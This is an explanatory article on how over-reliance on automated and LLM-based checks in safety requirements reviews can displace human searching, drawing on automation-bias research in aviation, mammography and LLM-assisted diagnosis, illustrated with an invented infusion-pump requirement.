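# Over-automation of safety reviews: how AI checks can displace human experts and let defects through

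## What is a safety requirements review, and when is it over-automated?

Before engineers build a system that could injure or kill people if it fails, such as a medical device or a railway control system, they write requirements, which state what the system must do and what it must never do. In a requirements review, also called a requirements inspection, people read the requirements systematically to find defects while these can still be fixed by changing only the text. Software now does part of that reading. Some of it matches words against a list, and some uses large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that read and write ordinary language. A review is over-automated when an organisation relies on these checks so much that it removes or weakens the human search for defects without evidence that the checks can replace it.

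Take an invented requirement for an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate:

> When the pump detects a blockage in the line, it shall stop the infusion and promptly sound an alarm.

The word "promptly" in a requirement is a defect because one programmer may take it to mean two seconds and another thirty, and a tester has no grounds for failing either version. Checking the text against a list of vague words would catch it. Requirements engineers call surface signs like this "smells". *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes them as warnings that deserve a closer look, since some turn out to be harmless in context.

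A nurse from an infectious-diseases ward would notice another defect. Some patients there are in single rooms with the door shut, and nobody in the corridor hears a bedside alarm. The requirement should also make the pump alert the nurses' station if no one answers within a set time. The existing wording is correct but incomplete, because a pump could meet the requirement exactly and still leave a patient without a drug for an hour.

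That makes the missing condition much harder to find than the vague word. A reader can see bad wording on the page, but can find a missing condition only by picturing the ward and comparing the document with it. Broccia and colleagues asked the participants in their experiment to look for nine types of smell, among them subjective words, weak verbs, unclear pronouns and contradictory numbers. All nine are properties of text that is already there, and none would lead a reader to think of the closed door. An LLM, unlike a word list, can at least propose missing conditions, though how often it proposes the right ones has to be measured.

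### How a formal review runs

The formal review comes from IBM. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) set out a procedure for examining program designs and code. Fagan had started in hardware, and later recalled that engineers there tried hard to find errors before production because, once an error was cast in silicon, they had to scrap the pieces, fix the design and run the whole batch again. Other organisations applied the procedure to requirements.

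A Fagan inspection starts with an overview, where the author explains the material to the team. Each member then studies the documents alone. At the meeting, a "reader" paraphrases the text piece by piece, and the others interrupt when something looks wrong. A moderator logs each defect with its type and severity and stops the team from trying to solve it there, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. Sessions last two hours at most, since defect detection tends to decline after that. The moderator issues a written report within a day, the author reworks the material, and the moderator then checks in a follow-up that every logged item has an answer. If the rework touched more than five per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again before the moderator signs the summary.

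Fagan treated solitary preparation mainly as study and expected the meeting to find most of the errors. In the later version that Porter and Votta tested in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (1998), reviewers look for defects alone and the meeting mostly collects what they found. With professional developers, the meetings found on average an extra 5.0% of the known faults but lost 6.7%, which were faults that someone had found alone but that never reached the team's list. With only twelve inspections, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign of a net gain. The defects were mostly found in the solitary reading, which is also the step that a tool can most easily take over.

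Fagan's usual team consisted of a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the designer, the programmer who would write the code, and a tester. A requirements review needs people who know the setting where the system will be used. For the pump, the nurse knows about doors, night shifts and alarms that staff have learned to ignore. A pharmacist knows which drugs a patient cannot go without for even a few minutes. The software engineer asks what the pump does when two alarms coincide, the tester asks how to measure "promptly", and a safety engineer checks that each known hazard has a requirement to control it.

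There is some evidence that people from outside computing make useful reviewers. In *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008) report an experiment with over 70 professionals at Microsoft. Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more requirements defects than the computer scientists did. Experience of writing requirements also helped, while a higher degree or prior experience in industry made no significant difference. These results count against choosing reviewers by technical seniority, though they don't prove that a nurse would find more defects than a programmer in the pump's requirements.

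Many organisations never run a full Fagan inspection. Jeary, Phalp and colleagues (2011), in *Can using Fagan Inspections improve the quality of specification in 2011?*, described the method as obsolete in the software industry despite the evidence in its favour. An AI check may therefore replace a much looser review than the one Fagan designed.

### How many defects people miss

Even a well-run review misses many faults. Porter and Votta gave 18 developers at Lucent Technologies, in teams of three, the requirements for a water-level monitoring system and a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, all naturally occurring. Each reviewer had two hours alone, then up to two hours with their team. Teams that read in the ordinary way, with or without a checklist, found 21% of the known faults. When each reviewer followed a set procedure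 for finding one class of fault, teams found 38%.

These figures are for teams, and individuals can only have done worse. The meetings added nothing on balance, so a team's list was roughly all the faults its members had found separately. A typical professional reading in the ordinary way missed something like four faults in five, or more.

The 21% figure may not hold for other reviews, because only six teams took part and most of the text was in a formal tabular notation that few companies use. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) pooled studies of inspections of all kinds and found that the median inspection caught 30% of defects, with results from 8.5% to 92.7%. Fagan reported 82% for a business program at the insurer Aetna, but that was an inspection of design and code, and the total included only errors that had surfaced by the end of six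 months' use, so defects that stayed hidden did not lower the rate.

Different readers miss different faults. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, analyses experiments in which several teams of three students inspected the same requirements, where the experimenters had planted faults. On a railway traffic control system, one team found 35% of the faults on average, and nine teams together found 78%. The paper explains this pattern with a simple model. If one team has probability *p* of finding a given fault, then *j* independent teams find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*j*, which rises quickly with *j* for most faults. But *p* is zero for some faults, so no number of similar teams will find them. This limited the share of faults that teams could find to about 80% for students near the end of their degree and about 60% for students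 who had completed one year.

In the pump example, the model gives a reason to worry about which reviewers are removed. Nine teams of programmers might all have a *p* of zero for the closed door, in which case adding a nurse might help where adding a tenth team would not.

### Recall, vetting and automation bias

Suppose the pump's full specification has 400 requirements, 40 of them defective, and an automated check reports 60 defects, 30 of them real. Its recall, the share of all real defects that it finds, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. (Fagan's "error detection efficiency" is the same measure.) Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

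Somebody then has to go through the 60 reports and throw out the false ones. Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, calls this job "vetting" and calls a person's reading of the whole document "searching". Berry also calculates how much reading vetting saves. If a fraction λ of the items in the document are defective, and the tool has recall *R* and precision *P*, its list makes up λ*R*/*P* of the document. For the pump that is 0.10 × 0.75 / 0.50, or 15%, so the reviewer reads 60 requirements instead of 400.

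The vetter is spared reading 340 requirements, but those requirements contain ten defects. Vetting can only remove items from the list, so it raises precision but cannot raise recall. Berry notes that it nearly always lowers recall slightly, because vetters also discard some real defects.

A recall figure also depends on which defects the evaluators counted. The closed-door problem isn't in the wording of any of the 400 statements, so an evaluation that covered only wording wouldn't count it. An LLM check in *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) found over 98% of the defects involving "weak words", with a precision of about 55%, before anyone had given it examples to learn from. That is an impressive result for words like "promptly", but it doesn't show whether the check would find the problem at the nurses' station.

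Suppose the tool's report on the alarm requirement marks only the word "promptly". The reviewer replaces it with "within two seconds" and moves on. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search and judgement, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory. The reviewer has made an omission error, missing the closed door because the tool did not report it.

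A commission error is the opposite case, in which the reviewer follows advice that is wrong. The tool might report a contradiction between "stop the infusion" and another requirement, under which the pump keeps a trickle of fluid running after a dose ends, and might suggest "slow" in place of "stop". A reviewer who accepts has specified a pump that goes on pushing against a blocked line. (Porter and Votta use "omission" and "commission" for kinds of fault in a document. In the study of automation bias the words describe mistakes by the person using the aid.)

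### Three forms of over-automation

An organisation can over-automate the pump's review by removing the reviewer. If the manufacturer buys the tool, stops inviting the nurse, and sends the tool's report straight to the author, nobody is left to notice the closed door.

It can also keep the nurse but cut the review hours, on the grounds that the tool has already dealt with the easy defects. But a missing condition takes the longest to find, because the reader has to think through a shift on the ward, and reviewers drop that kind of reading first when they have less time. Reviews were under time pressure long before AI. Fagan warned in 1976 that immediate deadlines push inspections into the background unless managers schedule them as firmly as other work.

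The nurse may also keep the same hours but only check the tool's list. Sometimes a manager sets the work up this way, and sometimes reviewers drift into it. In *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering and Software Engineering Tasks* (2017), Berry suspected that people may search less thoroughly when they know a tool will also run, but added that nobody had yet done the studies to test this.

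Vetting in place of searching is the hardest of these changes to see in the records. The sample report in Fagan's paper shows what a review normally records: names, counts of errors by type and severity, 9.0 person-hours of preparation, 8.8 of meeting, 8.0 of rework, 1.5 of follow-up, and the moderator's signature. If the company drops the nurse, a name disappears from the form, and if it cuts the time, the nine hours of preparation become three. A nurse who vets is still named on the form and may well fill the nine hours, because false reports take time to dismiss. The number of logged defects may even rise, since the tool supplies a long list, and the review could look better to an auditor than last year's. No field on the form separates defects the reviewer found from those the reviewer merely accepted, or shows which requirements nobody searched.

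A team can hand work to a tool without over-automating if someone has shown that the tool does the job as well as a person. Finding two requirements with the same number is a mechanical task that shouldn't take up a nurse's time. For tasks that need understanding, Berry's test is whether the tool has higher recall than people working by hand on the same material. Berry illustrates this with an invented human recall of 85%, but Porter and Votta's figure of 21% suggests that human recall may often be far lower, and some tools may exceed it.

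The test must compare the tool with reviewers on the kind of defect it would check for. A tool that is better than reviewers at spotting words like "promptly" should take over only the search for vague words. The test must also compare how many defects people find with the tool and without it, as Berry argued in 2017. If the tool fails this test on a system that has to be highly dependable, someone must still search the whole document by hand. It would not be over-automation for a pump maker to use the tool to find vague words and spend the hours saved on the nurse's review.

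## Why do people search less carefully after a machine has checked?

Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators. By the 1990s, cockpit computers were monitoring the instruments and alerting pilots to problems, and psychologists working with NASA tested whether pilots would then stop monitoring the instruments themselves. These experiments have a major advantage over studies of real work because the researchers knew exactly which events the computers had missed.

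### A simulated flight with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the central experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each sat alone at a screen divided into four. In one quarter they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another they watched a map and pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a waypoint. A third quarter held four gauges, and students had ten seconds to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone. Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 waypoint and gauge events in all.

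Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events in the last quarter of the screen and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and on six others it gave advice that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Both groups had the same events on the same instruments, so the difference comes from having the aid. When the aid gave a false directive, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today (2000) gives the same rates in its account of the study. (One passage in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on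 the unannounced events at 65%, but the averages give 59%.)

The aided group still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for the students working alone. It handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid was right and about six fewer where the aid was wrong. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which events are missed. If a tool helps a reviewer catch ten more words like "promptly" but makes them miss the closed door, the review finds more defects and still leaves the pump more dangerous.

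The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning that it was imperfect. They relied on it anyway, and those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66).

Although the aided students paid less attention to the gauges, they kept the symbol on target no better than the students without the aid and found the session just as difficult. This experiment therefore does not support managers' frequent argument that a checking tool lets reviewers concentrate on harder problems.

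### Professional pilots

Students earning course credit have little reason to care about a simulated gauge, so the researchers also tested pilots. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

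Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised cockpits for both kinds of error. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that had never been there. They had expected the other indicators to match the computer, and later believed they had seen them match. Similarly, a reviewer may sign a statement that they read all 400 requirements and sincerely believe it, even though they didn't.

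### Where attention goes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an earlier experiment on this kind of neglect, in which 40 people flew a simulation in four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

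When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So people stop watching a machine when something else needs their attention and they have had no recent reason to check it. The machine's presence alone doesn't take away their ability to monitor it.

A requirements reviewer who fits the reading around other deadlines is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks. Setting aside a morning for the review would remove some of the competing demands, but the tool's report adds others. The reviewer has to decide on each of the sixty reported defects, which leaves less attention for the 340 requirements that the tool did not flag. The reported defects are also the part of the job that others will notice if the reviewer skips it.

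Parasuraman and Manzey built a general account on results like these in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their view that complacency (relying on the automation) and bias (adopting its advice without independent verification) both come from how people allocate limited attention. People with several things to watch look most often where they are most likely to learn something new. If a machine nearly always reports when a gauge turns red, checking the gauge rarely reveals anything new, so people check it less. They then miss events that the machine fails to report, which is an omission error. When the machine gives advice, they act on it without looking at the instruments, or look without taking in what they show, which leads to commission errors.

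In her interview with Aviation Today and in the published study, Skitka offered more social explanations: people take mental shortcuts, tend to slack off when someone else shares the work, and defer to a computer that seems cleverer than they are. These explanations are compatible with the attentional account, and the correlation with off-loaded responsibility supports them. But the attentional account better explains why Parasuraman's participants did well when they had nothing else to do.

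Training and stern reminders are unlikely to help much, because they address ignorance and carelessness, while somebody who looks less often at a gauge that the machine nearly always covers is behaving fairly sensibly. Experience with a good tool only confirms the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts show complacency and bias as novices do, and that neither practice nor instructions can be relied on to prevent them.

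A second experiment in Skitka's report tested instructions on 144 students using the same simulator. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's directives and others that they must. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither the order nor the prompt reduced errors. A third form of training explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students given this training followed an average of 2.59 of six false directives, against 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

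This split makes sense because a false directive shows the person where to look, so someone who has learned to be suspicious can check it at a glance. An unannounced event gives no such cue, and the only defence is to keep watching everything. By the same reasoning, training might teach a reviewer to question a tool's suggestion to replace "stop the infusion" with "slow the infusion", but it would do much less to make the reviewer think of a patient behind a closed door.

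### Accountability and second checkers

Organisations often try to keep reviewers alert by making them answerable for the result. Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether this works. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots whom the experimenters made accountable performed no differently from the rest. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only by looking back through the data, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

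Perhaps the students had more room to improve. Pilots already feel personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft, and an experimenter's demand adds little to that. Professional reviewers of safety requirements are probably more like the pilots, in which case requiring one more signature on the form will not change much.

Adding a second person is the other common safeguard. Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped watch for events while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs made just as many errors of both kinds. Skitka had half expected this from earlier research on "social loafing", the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. In one earlier study, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Working together doesn't seem to help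 people search pictures either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Jeremy Wolfe's group had two people share the same visual search, they found no more of the rare targets.

Extra checkers add most when each searches independently, which would explain why these findings seem to contradict the requirements experiments by Kantorowitz and colleagues. In those experiments, nine teams together found more than twice as many planted faults as a single team. The teams worked separately and pooled their lists afterwards. Skitka's pairs sat at one screen, with one aid prompting both of them and one person pressing the buttons, so whatever made the pilot less careful could affect the co-pilot too. Reviewers who start from the same tool's report have also lost some of their independence, both from the tool and from each other.

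### When defects become rare

Even a reviewer who ignores the tool's report and reads the whole document faces another difficulty, because the tool has left fewer defects to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that their searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

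People can miss a target because they cannot tell it from its surroundings or because they have become reluctant to report it. Signal detection theory calls the first a matter of sensitivity and the second a matter of criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity shifts the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but has no reliable effect on sensitivity. People searching for rare things can still recognise them, but they require more evidence before reporting one. According to a leading model, they also give up sooner. Rarity may also let their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that were present in 10% or 50% of trials,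 and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so expertise offers no obvious protection. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average shift is probably somewhat smaller than 1.8.

When the defects a good checking tool finds are corrected before human review, few are left for the reviewer to find. In the pump example, the tool found 30 of the 40 defects in 400 requirements. If the author corrects those before the nurse starts reading, ten remain, and the rate falls from one in ten requirements to one in 40. A tool that found 95% of the defects would leave two, or one in 200. The better the tool, the more pages the nurse reads without finding anything, and the more reasonable it seems to read the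 next page quickly.

How much this matters for requirements is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moves roughly in proportion to the drop in prevalence, and nearly all the experiments started from a prevalence of 50%. A fall from 10% to 2.5% should therefore shift a reader's criterion much less than the laboratory figures suggest. But differences between low rates can matter a great deal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

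The prevalence effect cannot by itself leave the document with more defects than it would have had without the tool. A nurse who reads alone and catches 30% of the 40 defects leaves 28. With the tool, ten remain even if the nurse finds nothing. The danger is that these ten are the defects the tool could not detect, and many will be missing conditions like the closed door. Suppose the nurse would have caught four of them when every page had something wrong, and now catches one. The finished document has far fewer defects than it would have had without the tool, but three more of the kind that only the nurse was likely to notice.

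Researchers have found this effect hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got immediate feedback. But this also made people report more targets that weren't there.

### What is known about current AI

Unlike the cockpit aids in these experiments, which gave short, fixed messages, an LLM writes paragraphs, takes on almost any task and gives reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with the new tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so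 took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

The attentional account predicts the result about effort. That result is bad news for requirements work, because a reviewer can reject a false report about "promptly" in seconds but has to work out what is missing and write it to correct a report that wrongly calls the alarm requirement complete.

One might hope that an AI's explanations would help people to catch its mistakes. The findings are mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible, which would be a benefit only if the output were right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it. Explanations helped when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. (Making people decide before they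 see the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance.)

Checking a reported defect is usually easier than searching for one. If the tool reports that two requirements conflict, it quotes both and gives reasons, which the reviewer can check. A missed defect comes with no explanation, so the reviewer has to search for it. An LLM may make this problem worse than a word list does, because it can write a confident paragraph about why a requirement is clear, complete and testable. A word list that finds nothing wrong prints nothing, so it gives the reviewer no argument that the requirement is sound.

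*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging answers from an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Its two studies suggest that it is hard to give these people useful help. More accurate models make judging harder in one way, because people get fewer chances to learn when to doubt them.

### From the cockpit to the document

A reviewer is under less moment-to-moment pressure than a pilot. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and anyone looking elsewhere lost the chance to respond. A requirement stays on the page, so the nurse can think about the alarm requirement and come back to it later. A brief lapse of attention should therefore do less harm, unless the schedule allows only one quick pass.

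Feedback also differs between the laboratory and real reviews. In many prevalence experiments, searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback increased the shift in criterion by about one standard deviation. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was present, which teaches people to expect none. In a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found no ordinary prevalence effect when participants got no feedback. Requirements reviewers rarely get feedback, as is usual in real checking work. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested how well security professionals spot fake identity cards, points out that nobody would need a screener if somebody already knew whether the screener was right. So the prevalence effect may well be weaker in a requirements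 review than in the laboratory.

Lack of feedback can also make reviewers less careful. Parasuraman's participants stayed alert when the automation's performance changed every ten minutes, presumably because they kept noticing its mistakes. A reviewer who never learns what the tool missed has no such reminder. If anyone discovers the closed door, it will probably be years later, after an incident on a ward, when the reviewer is working on something else.

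The largest difference is how hard an answer is to verify. The students in the simulator could check the aid at a glance, against instruments on the same screen that they knew to be perfectly accurate, and they still missed 41% of what it left out. No instrument shows which conditions are missing from a specification, so the nurse can find out whether the tool missed any only by doing the search that the company bought it to avoid.

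## What happened when automated checks were given to medical experts?

When a radiologist overlooks a cancer on a screening scan, it is often found within a few years, because the woman develops symptoms or a later scan shows a tumour. Medical researchers can therefore count what experts missed while working with a machine, which is much harder to do for reviews of requirements. The two jobs are otherwise fairly similar, since in both an expert searches mostly sound material for something serious. The medical findings span more than twenty years and are mixed. Early screening software did little good and some harm, but in a recent Swedish trial AI took over part of the radiologists' work and there was no sign that more cancers were missed.

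Medical papers call the share of cancers that a reader finds "sensitivity", which is the same thing as recall. The share of healthy women whom the reader correctly clears is "specificity". (To "recall" a woman, in screening, is to call her back for more tests.)

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved ImageChecker, an early form of computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD marks areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might show cancer, and the person reading the X-ray decides what they are. According to the product's labelling, using ImageChecker as directed did not increase the chance of missing a cancer.

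A British trial seemed to support this. Fifty professionals read 180 mammograms with and without the software's marks, which on average made no significant difference. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers behaved when it failed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the software had correctly marked only ten of those. Twenty readers from the earlier trial saw the cases with the marks, and 19 other readers saw them without.

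| What the software did with the cancer | Found by readers with CAD | Found by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with CAD may simply have been weaker or more cautious. They did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, though that difference could be chance. Weaker or more cautious readers can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the gap was nine percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones. When six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram are excluded, readers with CAD found 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

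Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could mislead a reader. The reader might search a scan less thoroughly because the software had marked nothing on it, or might notice something odd, see no mark beside it and decide it was harmless, although the makers had never designed the software to tell harmless features from dangerous ones.

The software's many false alarms may have made both mistakes more tempting. In an earlier evaluation, it placed about two marks on every case. At that rate, a thousand women would receive about 2,000 marks, and if five of them have cancer, a mark means very little and an unmarked scan starts to look reassuring. A requirements checker that raises many false alarms could have the same effect. After dismissing thirty false reports, a reviewer might well assume that a requirement with no report is sound.

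Some readers hadn't noticed how badly the software was doing. Only ten returned the final questionnaire. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

Another study found the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Patient Care's *Mammograms Meaning Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, when the computer didn't mark a visible mass, doctors found it 37.4% of the time without the computer's help and 30.1% of the time with it. They found 82.7% of the marked masses without help and 83.1% with it.

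### Who gained and who lost

An average of no effect can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial to look for both. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it unaided. They measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell cancers from healthy scans and 1 for someone who never errs. They used regression to estimate how the computer's marks changed the chance that a reader of a given skill would find a cancer of a given difficulty.

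Computer-aided detection (CAD) raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity to the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. The six most skilled readers found about 40% of the 15 harder cancers without CAD, and their sensitivity to those cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points when they used it.

The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after looking at the data. With only six readers in the top group, the loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points. Also, some of the best performers in one reading were just lucky and would do worse the next time under any conditions. The researchers doubted that this affected the result much, because a reader's skill score was only weakly related to how many cancers that reader found.

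The result is plausible because the software marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, so it mostly pointed to cancers people would have found anyway. The missing marks could mislead only readers who were good enough to find the unmarked cancers themselves. In the pump review, the nurse who would think of the closed door is like those six readers. A trial that averaged over all reviewers and defects could find no effect even if the tool made that nurse less likely to speak up.

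### CAD in ordinary practice

Many American clinics were already using CAD by the time these analyses appeared. Fenton and colleagues followed 222,135 women at 43 sites from 1998 to 2002, and seven of the sites adopted CAD during that period. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, specificity at those seven sites fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the share of positive readings that turned out to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. MDedge's *Computer Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that the biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%, while sensitivity rose only slightly. The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, and it came mainly from cancers still confined to the milk ducts. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared readings of digital mammograms with and without CAD and also found no improvement in accuracy.

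Fenton's figures therefore show more false alarms but no overall increase in missed cancers. This is compatible with Alberdi's experiment, in which the software had failed on two-thirds of the cancers. In a clinic it would fail much less often, and small gains elsewhere could mask a loss on the unmarked cancers.

CAD had a more favourable result in a trial that tested it as a substitute for a person. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each scan. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial by Gilbert and colleagues (2008), concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it.

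### Wrong advice from newer AI

Unlike CAD, which only marked places on an image, newer systems offer a conclusion, so researchers can test how often experts adopt a wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with ratings supposedly from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong ratings affected inexperienced readers most, but they also misled very experienced ones. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the researchers had expected the less experienced in particular to be swayed.

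*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff with a real AI that made natural errors. Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need a minimum share to work reliably. The staff did this for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's figure on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and often substantially wrong on the others.

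On average it helped. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when people could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But a laboratory may care less about the exact percentage than about whether it reaches 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 judgements, or 7%, someone who had been on the correct side of that line followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others the AI drew someone from the wrong side to the correct one. So the AI improved the average estimate while slightly worsening the decision that depended on it. (Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.)

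The experiment also measured anchoring, the influence of a figure that a person has already seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Time pressure did not make people move to the wrong side of the 25% line more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19. More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Requirements reviewers rarely estimate percentages, but they grade the severity of defects, and a tool that suggests a grade could influence their grading in the same way.

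### Doctors advised by language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no errors.

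*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI's advice, so their training had not put them off using it. The training also did not fully protect them when the advice was wrong. The trial measured how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone.

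Two trials from 2026 included unaided doctors, and both found that AI helped overall. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Advice with step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points, and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Both of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

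The list did worst because radiologists followed it even when it was wrong. When its top diagnosis was mistaken, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for mistaken step-by-step advice. The step-by-step advice was also correct more often, but its advantage remained after the researchers allowed for that. They point to older research on how people judge whether a list of possible causes is complete, which found that the more causes a list names, the less people think about the ones it leaves out.

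A requirements checker normally lists more than five items. If the same thing happens in a review, twelve plausible reports on the pump's alarm section would make the section look thoroughly examined, and the reviewer would be less likely to ask what else could go wrong on a ward.

The other trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis before answering with doctors who saw it afterwards. It gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after seeing it and revising their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group.

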